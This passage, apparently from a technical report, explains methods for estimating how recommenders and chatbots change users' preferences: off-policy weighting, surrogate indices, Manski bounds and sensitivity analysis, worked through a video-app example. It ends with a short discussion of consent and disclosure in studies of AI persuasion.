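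estimate = model's prediction + weight × (what happened − model's prediction)

Jiang and Li apply this correction at every step. The large weights then multiply only the model's errors, which are small if the model is good, and correct weights remove the model's bias even if it is bad. But even a good model can't predict exactly how each person will change, so some error remains. In the coin-toss example, a model that correctly gave everyone a 60% chance of becoming keen would cut the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.16.

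Jiang and Li proved that this limit is inherent. Without assumptions about how people's past affects their future, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than a doubly robust estimator with a perfect model.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a person's present state contains everything relevant about her past, so an analyst can weight records by state instead of by whole history. Suppose the app's logs showed which users were keen and which were casual. In the long run, half the users are keen when coin tosses choose between heavy and light weeks, and 60% are keen under constant heavy exposure. The analyst weights records of keen users by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 and records of casual users by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, then doubles the weights for heavy weeks and drops the light weeks. The largest weight is 2.4, however long the record.

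The analyst can calculate the 60% from how often users changed state in heavy weeks, without running the new system. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that a single long record can be enough if the dynamics stay the same over time. If the dynamics change, long evaluations are feasible only for policies close to the old one.

Learned simulators don't use weights. Their estimates vary less from sample to sample, but Jiang and Li warn that the bias from a wrong model is hard to measure from the data. Carroll and colleagues' network had this problem when it got the sign of one effect wrong.

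Some newer simulators use language models to imitate users. In one test, *AlignUSER* (2026) predicted 51% of people's next actions, compared with 24% for the best earlier simulator. The paper also compares the simulator with 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, where the main measure was the number of pages people visited. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) adds memory and fatigue to its simulated users.

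### When the record leaves out the preference

Apps cannot record which users are keen. If the recorded state leaves this out, every week looks alike, and state weighting just compares heavy weeks with light weeks in the old logs. Users would click at a rate of 0.41 at the end of heavy weeks and 0.39 at the end of light ones. The method would therefore predict a difference of 0.02 between constant heavy and constant light exposure, when the true long-run difference is 0.11, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

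*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) makes the same point about health apps that don't record people's moods. Treating the whole history as the state would fix the bias but bring back the million-fold weights. Hu and Wager compromise by weighting only the most recent steps.

In the coin-toss example, one user in 1,024 has had heavy exposure for the last ten weeks. Once the population has settled, 59.4% of these users are keen, close to the true 60%. With 10 million users, the standard error is below 0.01.

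This works because users in the example forget quickly. Each week of heavy exposure removes a quarter of the remaining influence of earlier weeks. If that influence lasted for years, ten weeks would miss most of the effect, so the method is weakest for the lasting changes that people worry about most.

Hu and Wager prove that no method can learn at a faster rate than this one without further assumptions. In their hard case, people move along a ladder of hidden states. Each treated step usually moves a person up one rung, and one untreated step sends her back to the bottom. Few people in the old logs reach the top, but far more would under a policy that always treats. Tastes might work like this if a genre grows on people only after weeks of unbroken exposure.

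Other methods use what people did before and after each moment as two noisy measurements of their hidden state. For example, each click could score 2 and each skip −0.5. Keen users, who click 60% of the time, would average 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. Casual users, who click 20% of the time, would average 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The average score across all users would therefore equal the share of users who are keen, even if nobody knows which users those are.

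Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, look for scores of this kind whose average in each hidden state equals the long-run reward from that state. The analyst doesn't need to know the click rates, because the right scores must satisfy a balance equation for users with every kind of past record. The method has three main requirements:

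- Upcoming observations must carry enough information about the hidden state for suitable scores to exist.
- Past records must also distinguish the hidden states.
- The old policy must sometimes have put people in every hidden state that the new one would.

Nobody can check the last requirement directly. If a new chatbot creates a kind of attachment that no earlier chatbot did, the old logs contain no records of people who felt it.

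The scores also become very large, positive or negative, when the states look alike. If keen and casual users clicked 42% and 38% of the time, the scores would have to be 15.5 and −9.5, and a little noise in the click rate would cause a large error in the estimate. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that such quantities can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, which would cancel the method's advantage. It also identifies further conditions on the data that prevent this.

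These methods assume that the old policy acted only on recorded information. A company can often ensure this for its own software, but an outside researcher may not know what information the software used. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) covers old policies that responded to the hidden state itself, as when a doctor prescribes a drug mainly to wealthier patients but the records omit wealth. Ordinary weights can then be wrong by any amount.

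Their correction again uses past and future observations as *proxies*, or noisy stand-ins for the hidden state. It needs at least as many distinct observations as hidden states, so with only clicks and skips it could handle only two preference states. In that case, last week's click must also help predict this week's, whatever the app showed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), proxy methods generally need a treatment-side proxy and an outcome-side proxy, each satisfying independence conditions given the hidden state. A survey answer and a click might meet these requirements.

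### Predicting the long term from the short term

Companies more often run a short experiment and extrapolate. Athey and colleagues' *surrogate index*, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reviews, does this in three steps:

1. In old data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from people's background and short-term measures, such as two weeks of clicks.
2. Run a short experiment, and use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome.
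3. Compare the average predictions for the two groups.

Besides random assignment, this requires *surrogacy* and *comparability*. Surrogacy means that among people with the same background and short-term measures, knowing which system they used does not help predict their long-term outcome. Comparability means that the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the old data and the experiment.

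Surrogacy can fail when preferences change, even if the short-term measure is the preference itself. Suppose the video app has always given light exposure and now tests heavy exposure on new users. After one week, 15% of the heavy group and 5% of the light group are keen, a difference of 10 percentage points. In the old data, people who were keen after one week were 32 percentage points more likely than casual users to be keen in week 8. The index therefore predicts a week-8 effect of 10 × 0.32, or about 3 percentage points. If heavy exposure continues, the true effect will be 30 percentage points.

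The week-one measurement was perfect, but it couldn't include the effects of seven more weeks of heavy exposure. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that short experiments have this problem with any permanent change to a service, because the change keeps affecting people after the experiment ends.

Hidden differences between people are another source of bias. Someone with plenty of free time uses an app a lot this week and will probably still use it next year, so an index trained on such people will overstate how much a rise in this week's use improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel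 Actions* (2024) gives the example of frequent health reminders, which can make people more active at first but less active later, or drive them to quit the programme.

Kallus and Mao (2020) say in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong surrogate conditions almost always fail in practice. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) warns of bias when the link between short-term and long-term outcomes differs between groups.

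Researchers have developed versions for treatments that continue. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) estimates how the measures in one period lead to those in the next, and can assume straight-line relationships to keep the amount of data manageable. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) extrapolates beyond the end of the experiment. Working out a and b from the first two weeks of the running example is a simple case of this extrapolation.

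*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines surrogates with off-policy weights. Its method, LOPE, splits the long-term outcome into a part that short-term measures explain and a part that depends on what the system showed. For the first part, LOPE weights logs by how common their short-term results would be under the new policy. These weights vary less than weights on individual recommendations. LOPE estimates the second part with a model. Its estimates are unbiased if surrogacy holds or if the model correctly predicts the long-term differences between recommendations that have the same short-term results.

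### Checks against longer experiments

Saito and colleagues, most of whom worked at Spotify, tested LOPE on a music streaming service. About four million users received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. Each method used old logs and the first week's data to predict streams in week 3. The table shows the mean squared errors, in thousandths:

| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
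|---|---|---|---|
| LOPE | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Doubly robust | 8.1 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Surrogates only | 8.3 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Weights only | 8.5 | 9.7 | 6.6 |

LOPE had the lowest error each time, but the doubly robust method's squared errors were only 9 to 15% larger, which makes its typical error about 4 to 7% larger. "Long-term" here meant only two weeks beyond the short-term data.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 A/B tests at Netflix to compare predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The predictions and results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time.

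The index identified 65% of the changes that had a significant positive effect after 63 days. Of the changes it recommended launching, 79% had such an effect, and none had a significant negative effect. The outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the 14 used to compute the index, which made it easier to predict.

Longer checks have given mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that the surrogate index, using little more than a month of data, matched the effect measured on 18 months of revenue. Sigerson and colleagues report less encouraging results from a 21-month experiment that varied how many adverts people heard on the radio service Pandora. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Predictions of the long-term effects from ordinary, non-randomised data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

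Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time, and found that the short-term effect on a measure was often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term effect on the same measure. But public evidence is scarce, and platforms tend to stop tests with very large effects early. Known reversals often involve the quality of content:

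- Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from a random group's feeds. Activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.
- Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year.

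In all three cases, a company that wanted more use in the long run would have made the wrong choice by relying on the early results. The reversals might have happened because people's preferences changed, or because people learned how much of the feed was worth their time.

Optimising for a surrogate can also make it useless. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and starts sending everyone a notification on day seven. More people will then be active that day, but their activity no longer predicts whether they will be active after sixty.

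All these checks used engagement, retention or revenue as the outcome, and none measured what people wanted. People also return out of habit, so a system that created a compulsive habit would score well even on an index that predicted retention perfectly.

The same methods could predict preferences if platforms measured them in their long experiments, for instance by offering people random menus or by asking the same survey questions at the start and end. Even a few such experiments would show whether early measurements predict later preferences. Building an index from experiments alone would take more experiments. Sigerson and colleagues note that it requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many companies have too few even to build one for engagement.

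## How far can an estimate of influence be trusted?

In the running example, heavy exposure raises the long-run share of keen users from 0.33 to 0.60, an effect of 0.27. An analyst would have to estimate the weekly chances that produce these shares, and small errors in those estimates can change the calculated effect a lot.

Suppose a researcher estimates that a casual user's chance of becoming keen is 0.12 a week under heavy exposure and 0.08 under light exposure. The true values are 0.15 and 0.05, so each estimate is off by only 0.03. Her estimates give a long-run share of keen users of 0.12/0.22 = 0.55 under heavy exposure and 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 under light exposure. She therefore estimates the effect at 0.10, when the true effect is 0.27.

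A mistake in the choice model can instead make the estimate too high. The long-run click rates are 0.44 under heavy exposure and 0.33 under light exposure. If the analyst assumes that keen users click with probability 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6, she needs more keen users to account for the same clicks. Her estimated shares of keen users become 0.80 and 0.44, and the estimated effect rises to 0.36.

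Her wrong model fits both average click rates perfectly. Individual records would expose the mistake in this case, because people repeat their clicks more often than the model allows. With 80% of users keen and a gap of 0.3 between the two click rates, the excess of clicks in consecutive weeks could be at most 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.0144, but in the logs it is 0.0288. Other mistakes are harder to catch. When Norets and Shimizu stopped assuming logit noise in a model of medical care and absence from work, they became less certain about people's preferences and about how people would behave in changed circumstances.

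### Why slow changes are the hardest to forecast

We can work out how much a small error in a, the weekly chance of becoming keen, matters. Suppose the estimate of a is too high by δ. Only casual users can become keen, so each week the forecast wrongly converts δ · (1 − k) of the population, where k is the keen share. A fraction r = 1 − a − b of that mistake survives into the next week, when a new mistake of the same size joins it. The total builds up to

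δ · (1 − k) · (1 + r + r² + …) = δ · (1 − k)/(a + b) = δ · b/(a + b)²

The last step uses 1 − k = b/(a + b). The multiplier b/(a + b)² is 1.6 under heavy exposure and 4.4 under light exposure, so an error of 0.01 in a moves the long-run share by about 0.016 in the heavy group and 0.044 in the light group. This is why the light group caused most of the error in the first example, and why an analyst with a limited budget should spend more of it on that group.

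Errors in b, the chance of losing interest, matter less if both groups share them. If the true value is 0.10 and an analyst uses 0.12 for both groups, she gets an effect of 0.26, which is nearly right. If she uses 0.12 only for the heavy group, she gets 0.22.

If tastes change ten times more slowly, a is 0.005 for the light group and 0.015 for the other, and b is 0.01. The long-run shares stay the same, but the multipliers grow tenfold. An error of 0.01 in the light group's a would then raise its estimated share from 0.33 to 0.60, and the estimated effect would fall to zero.

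Random errors in a shrink when switches are rare, but only by a factor of about three. To forecast the slower population equally well, the analyst would need more than ten times as many observations. Systematic errors, such as false switches caused by wrong survey answers, may not shrink at all. So the changes that last longest, which people have most reason to worry about, are the hardest to forecast.

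### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in reinforcement learning research, is a general limit on this kind of error. If the same policy runs in the true dynamics and in a model of them, and each step earns a score between 0 and 1, the lemma limits how far the model's predicted total can be from the true total.

Let ε be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, adding up the absolute errors over all possible next states. Let ρ be the largest error in the score for one step. Over H steps, the error in the total is at most

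ρ · H + ε · H(H − 1)/4

Errors in the scores add up in proportion to time, but errors in the dynamics can grow with the square of time, because a wrong prediction about this week's preferences also makes the predictions for every later week less accurate.

In the running example, let the score be 1 for every week in which a user is keen. The total is then her number of keen weeks. If the analyst uses 0.12 for a when it is really 0.15, the probability of becoming keen is off by 0.03 and so is the probability of staying casual, which makes ε equal to 0.06. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a stricter limit, which takes into account that a model can't be wrong about more than 100% of the people. The table compares both limits with the actual error for a user who starts out casual:

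| Forecast | Actual error in keen weeks | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 52 weeks | 2.9 | 39.8 | 25.5 |

The longer forecast covers 13 times as many weeks, but the original limit on its error is about 220 times as large. The actual error grows much less because users in the example change their minds often, which gradually erases earlier errors in the forecast.

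There is no such protection when tastes last. Lobel and Parr use an example that translates easily into preferences to show that their limit is the best possible. Suppose keen users never lose interest, but the model has 3% of them losing interest every week. It would predict 26.5 keen weeks in a year instead of the true 52, an error of 25.5 weeks.

An estimate can also be less accurate when the policy is new. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the model's average error on its training data. The limit in this version has an extra term, which grows as the new policy differs more from the one that collected the data.

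An analyst can't calculate the lemma's limit without knowing ε, so the lemma is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. She can check predicted clicks against real ones, but accurate click predictions don't guarantee accurate preference estimates, as Carroll and colleagues' network showed.

### Training a system against the model

Errors do more harm when a company uses the model to choose a policy. Suppose it compares 20 policies that would all produce a click rate of 0.44, and the model's prediction for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The company picks the policy with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest overestimate. That prediction will be about 0.48 on average. With 1,000 equally good policies, it would be about 0.50.

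Reinforcement learning searches through far more policies than that. It can also reach sequences of content that no real user has seen, where the model has no data to correct its estimates. A penalty on estimated influence doesn't solve this, because the search will favour policies whose influence the model underestimates.

Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the policy the model rates highest is at most the model's error about that policy plus its error about the policy that is actually best. That sum is at most twice the limit in the simulation lemma. This isn't very reassuring when the limit for a year is 25 weeks out of 52, because the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 50 weeks. A company can at least check its estimate of the chosen policy by testing it on people or data that played no part in choosing it.

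### What the logs show without a model

An analyst can also work out what can be inferred from the logs without any assumptions about how preferences change. Suppose 60% of an app's users had heavy exposure to a genre, and 70% of them are now keen on it. The other 40% had light exposure, and 20% of them are keen. For simplicity, assume the app can measure exactly who is keen.

The naive estimate of the effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It treats the two groups as alike apart from their exposure. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, took the opposite approach and let the unseen outcomes be anything at all:

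- **If everyone had heavy exposure:** the heavily exposed users contribute 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Nobody knows how the other 40% would have turned out, so the keen share lies between 0.42 and 0.82.
- **If everyone had light exposure:** the lightly exposed users contribute 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The other 60% are unknown, so the share lies between 0.08 and 0.68.

The effect is therefore at least 0.42 − 0.68 = −0.26 and at most 0.82 − 0.08 = 0.74.

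Before seeing the logs, the analyst knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1, so the logs halve the range. But *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that these bounds always include zero, so the analyst can never tell from the logs alone whether exposure makes people more or less keen. Adding more users doesn't narrow the range, because it comes from outcomes that nobody saw.

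### What extra assumptions add

To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume something. Economists often use two assumptions about direction:

- **Monotone treatment response:** heavy exposure never makes anyone less keen than light exposure would.
- **Monotone treatment selection:** if everyone had the same exposure, the people who actually got heavy exposure would be at least as keen, on average, as the others.

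Assuming monotone response rules out negative effects. Under monotone selection, at most 70% of the lightly exposed users would have been keen if heavily exposed, and at least 20% of the heavily exposed users would have been keen if lightly exposed. The effect can then be no larger than the naive estimate.

| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| Monotone response | 0 | 0.74 |
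| Monotone selection | −0.26 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 |
| Selection in the opposite direction | 0.50 | 0.74 |

In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper (1998) introduced the selection assumption and combined it with others to study how much schooling raises wages. Their assumption about test scores narrowed the range very little by itself, but all the assumptions together gave fairly tight bounds.

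The lower limit of zero comes from assuming monotone response, so it isn't evidence that the effect might be small. Jiang, Chiba and VanderWeele (2014) note in *Monotone Confounding, Monotone Treatment Selection and Monotone Treatment Response* that the limit is always zero under this assumption, even when monotone selection is also assumed. The logs also provide no evidence against a negative effect, which the assumption rules out.

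Both assumptions can fail on an app. Some people get bored with a genre when they see too much of it, which breaks monotone response. Monotone selection is plausible for a recommender that gives people more of what they like, but wrong for a campaign that promotes classical music to people who never listen to it. Jiang and colleagues also derive bounds for selection in this opposite direction. Under those bounds, the naive estimate of 0.5 is the smallest possible effect instead of the largest. An analyst therefore needs to know how the system chose whom to expose before picking an assumption.

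Some random variation in exposure can reveal more about influence than either assumption. Suppose the company had randomly given half its users a default setting that led 90% of them to heavy exposure, compared with 30% of the other half. Suppose also that the keen shares were 0.7 and 0.2 within each half, as before, and that the setting affected tastes only through exposure.

In the first half, only 10% of outcomes under heavy exposure are missing, so the share of people who would be keen if everyone had heavy exposure is between 0.63 and 0.73. Data from the other half put the share under light exposure between 0.14 and 0.44. The effect is therefore between 0.19 and 0.59. The analyst can now rule out an effect of zero without assuming anything about boredom or about who selects heavy exposure.

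Outside researchers also often rely on people's own reports of what they saw, which can be wrong. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* faces a similar problem, because its survey sometimes misrecords which children took part in the programme. It widens Manski's bounds to allow for these errors, then uses official figures on the total number of participants to limit how many errors there can be. A platform could help outside researchers set a similar limit by publishing how many users had each level of exposure.

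### How strong would hidden selection have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong hidden selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Its assumptions fall between those of the naive estimate, which allows for no hidden selection, and Manski's bounds, which allow for any amount.

Sensitivity analysis goes back to an argument about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. A year later, Cornfield and colleagues replied that if smoking were harmless, the predisposition would have to be nine times more common among smokers than non-smokers to account for the data (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Few people found that believable, which strengthened the case against smoking.

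A popular modern version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006. It concerns the odds of exposure, meaning the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it. The analyst first calculates each person's odds from the recorded facts. She then assumes that knowing everything relevant about the person, including hidden tastes, would multiply or divide those odds by at most a number Λ:

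1/Λ ≤ (odds given everything relevant)/(odds given the recorded facts) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden selection. In the example, 60% of users had heavy exposure, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With Λ = 2, a user's true odds could be from half to twice that, or 0.75 to 3, which means a 43% to 75% chance of heavy exposure.

This also limits the outcomes nobody saw. Among the heavily exposed users, 70% are keen and 30% are casual. If the lightly exposed users had received heavy exposure, each percentage would be between half and twice as large. Between 15% and 60% of them would therefore be casual, so between 40% and 85% would be keen. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 40% of the heavily exposed users would have been keen under light exposure.

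The keen share for the whole population is then between 0.58 and 0.76 if everyone has heavy exposure, and between 0.14 and 0.32 if everyone has light exposure. Subtracting gives an effect between 0.26 and 0.62. Other values of Λ give these ranges:

| Λ | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
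| 5 | −0.11 | 0.69 |
| No limit | −0.26 | 0.74 |

The conclusion that exposure makes people keener survives until Λ reaches 3.5, which here is just the ratio of the two keen shares, 0.7/0.2.

Whether a Λ of 3.5 is large depends on the system. It isn't large for a recommender, because recommenders are built to match exposure to taste. In the earlier example where exposure had no effect, 80% of keen users got heavy exposure, compared with 40% of all users. The odds were 4 and 0.67, and their ratio gives a Λ of 6. An analyst who had dismissed values above 3.5 as implausible would have been badly wrong about that app.

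She can do better by adding everything the recommender used, such as each user's viewing history, to the recorded facts, which leaves less for hidden taste to explain. To judge what remains, she can leave out a recorded fact, such as age, and see how much the odds change. If leaving out the most important fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.3, it seems less likely that hidden taste changes them by a factor of 3.5, though this is only a rough guide.

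An example from medicine shows the risk of trusting such judgements too far. Zhao and colleagues recall that a 1990 review of observational studies strongly supported the idea that carotenoids in food reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who had received beta carotene than among those who had not. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

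An overly wide range can also make a reliable result look doubtful. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, found that Zhao and colleagues' ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the older method allows for some patterns of selection that the recorded data already rule out. In one of their examples, if a recorded trait accounts for three quarters of the variation in outcomes, the older range is at least twice as wide as necessary.

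A single limit also has to hold for everyone, even though a few devoted fans may be nearly certain to get heavy exposure. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) lets a small share of people exceed the limit.

### Why the ranges widen with time

So far we have assumed that each user has a single level of exposure. But a recommender makes a new decision at every visit, and a small amount of hidden selection in each decision can add up over many visits.

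*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simple case, which can be adapted to the app. Suppose half the users are keen and half are casual, nobody ever changes, and exposure has no effect. Each week, a keen user has a 59% chance of heavy exposure and a casual user has a 41% chance, so the odds for keen users are twice those for casual ones.

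After one week, 59% of the heavily exposed users are keen, compared with 41% of the others, so the false effect is 0.17. After ten weeks, the analyst compares people who had heavy exposure every week with people who never did. Keen users are 2⁵ = 32 times as common as casual ones in the first group, and the reverse holds in the second. Keen users therefore make up 97% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the false effect is 0.94. Given enough users, standard off-policy evaluation would put a narrow confidence interval around this false effect.

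Because of this, Namkoong and colleagues regard evaluation as almost always unreliable when hidden factors affect every decision. They calculate useful bounds for cases where only one decision is affected. Their main example is a simulation of patients with sepsis, in which doctors use unrecorded information when they first decide whether to give antibiotics and follow standard protocols after that. The comparison between giving and withholding antibiotics held up until hidden selection reached 5.6 on their scale, compared with 1.75 for a cruder method. (Their scale compares the odds of any two people with the same record, so its values run roughly as the square of Λ.)

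An app could resemble this if new users pick their favourite topics at sign-up and the software then relies only on recorded data, but not if people keep searching for things for unrecorded reasons.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) allow hidden selection in every decision and still get useful bounds on long-run averages. Their method combines the marginal sensitivity model with the weighting of states described in the previous section. They also have to assume that past actions don't influence the hidden factors. Without this assumption, they warn, the analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative".

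A study of influence is about hidden preferences that the recommender changes, and these cannot meet this condition, though a passing mood could.

Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, measured how much the condition matters. He compared his own bounds, which assume that hidden factors are drawn afresh at every step, with Namkoong and colleagues' bounds, which allow them to persist. In one standard test, the old policy was worth −18.2 and the new one −15.7 if there was no hidden selection. With selection in a single decision, his worst case for the new policy was −16.0, still better than the old policy. The worst case that allowed for persistent factors was −64.5, too low to show which policy was better. Kallus and Zhou say that a fixed trait, such as wealth, also satisfies their condition, but Bruns-Smith treats all persistent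 factors as a separate and much harder problem.

Even passing moods widen the range of possible effects over time. Suppose half the casual users in the running example get heavy exposure each week, and hidden moods influence both who gets it and who becomes keen. With Λ = 2, the chance of becoming keen is between 0.11 and 0.23 under heavy exposure and between 0.04 and 0.08 under light exposure. The effect after one week is then between 0.04 and 0.19. If b is known to be 0.10, the long-run effect is between 0.10 and 0.42, a range about twice as wide.

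Knowledge about how people change can narrow the range again. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit on how strongly hidden factors can affect what happens next. In one of his four tests, setting this limit at 2 was enough to show that the new policy was better at every strength of hidden selection he tried. Experiments on how quickly people tire of a genre could supply such a limit for an app.

### Recommenders and chatbots

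Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that a company's estimates can be biased even if it records everything its own software uses. They say ordinary engineering practices make analysts ignore recorded facts, which causes the same bias as never recording them. For example, a company may split its recommender into separate modules, so that the model that predicts clicks leaves out something that another module used to choose the items.

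Some researchers have built sensitivity analysis into recommenders. *PUID* (2026) describes a method called Robust Deconfounder, which estimates a limit on hidden selection and trains the recommender to do well in the worst case within that limit. The method applies the same limit to all users and items. According to *PUID*, this underestimates the problem for users the company knows little about and overestimates it for the rest. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes a use of such methods at the travel site Booking.com.

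Robust Deconfounder is designed to improve recommendations, and there seems to be no published sensitivity analysis of whether a recommender or chatbot changed what people want. The simplest such analysis would take only a few lines of arithmetic.

Manski's reasoning applies, for example, to people who drop out of experiments. In the month-long trial of ChatGPT, 31.9% of the people analysed would choose an AI at the end, but the analysis covered only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. If nothing is known about the others, the share among everyone who enrolled could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. That range is far too wide, since the people who left would probably not all have made the same choice. But it shows how much the result depends on assuming that those who left resembled those who stayed.

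### Reporting a range

An assessment of a new system should give the range of effects under each set of assumptions, starting with the weakest. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds, so that readers can stop at the last one they believe. For the logs in the example, a company could write:

- The effect of heavy rather than light exposure on the share of keen users is between −0.26 and 0.74 with no assumptions.
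- It is between 0 and 0.50 if exposure never puts anyone off and the app favoured people who were already inclined to like the genre.
- It is between 0.26 and 0.62 if hidden tastes changed the odds of exposure by a factor of two at most, and it could be zero if they changed the odds by 3.5.

These ranges leave out sampling error, which matters in small studies. Zhao and colleagues account for it by drawing many random samples from the data and calculating the range in each. They then report an interval from a low percentile of the lower ends to a high percentile of the upper ends. The assessment should also state the comparison policy, how long people had used each system and how the company measured their preferences, since each can change the answer.

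Whether a range is narrow enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that launching the heavy policy brings 10 points of benefit, and that every 0.1 of shift in the keen share does 6 points of harm. The launch is worthwhile only if the shift is below about 0.17.

If the company trusts only that the effect lies between 0 and 0.50, either launching or holding back could be a mistake. Launching would lose 20 points if the effect is 0.50, while holding back would give up 10 points if it is zero. A company that wants to avoid the larger loss would hold back or run a trial. Kallus and Zhou likewise recommend using their bounds to decide where to collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace one.

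If the company is confident that Λ is no more than 2, the whole range from 0.26 to 0.62 lies above 0.17. It should hold back, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that decision. Hidden selection could change it only if Λ were at least about 2.4, enough to bring the effect down to 0.17. Bringing the effect down to zero would take a Λ of 3.5, so an assessment that reported only that figure would make the decision look more robust than it is.

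The figure of 6 points is a judgement about how bad the change in preferences is, and it cannot be calculated from the logs. The company also has an interest in setting the figure low, because it loses revenue if it wrongly holds back, whereas most of the harm from wrongly launching falls on its users. An assessment should therefore state the figure and who chose it, and show how the decision would change if the harm were twice as large.

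## When may researchers deliberately shift people's preferences?

When logs are consistent with a wide range of possible effects, a randomised trial can narrow that range. But a trial can measure how a system changes people's preferences only by letting it change some people's preferences. Drug trials also expose people to the effect being studied, so doctors describe the drug and ask patients for their consent. Researchers studying influence can't simply do the same, because fully describing the influence to participants can change the result.

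*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures to people talking with a persuasive chatbot about 60 British policy issues. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card saying that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label had little effect.

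Telling people that they are talking to an AI can make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against each participant's opinion on questions such as the best time of day to exercise. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others, falsely, that they were talking to a person. Those who were told it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. The researchers had to lie to one group to compare the effects of the two beliefs while keeping the partner the same.

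Most researchers withhold less than that. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) obtained informed consent from 514 people but did not point out how the chatbot framed its arguments, because participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want.

A hidden test can also show that a risk is smaller than it seemed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants were given a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Researchers who ran only the open version would probably have overestimated the danger from chatbots in ordinary use.

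### Facebook's emotional posts

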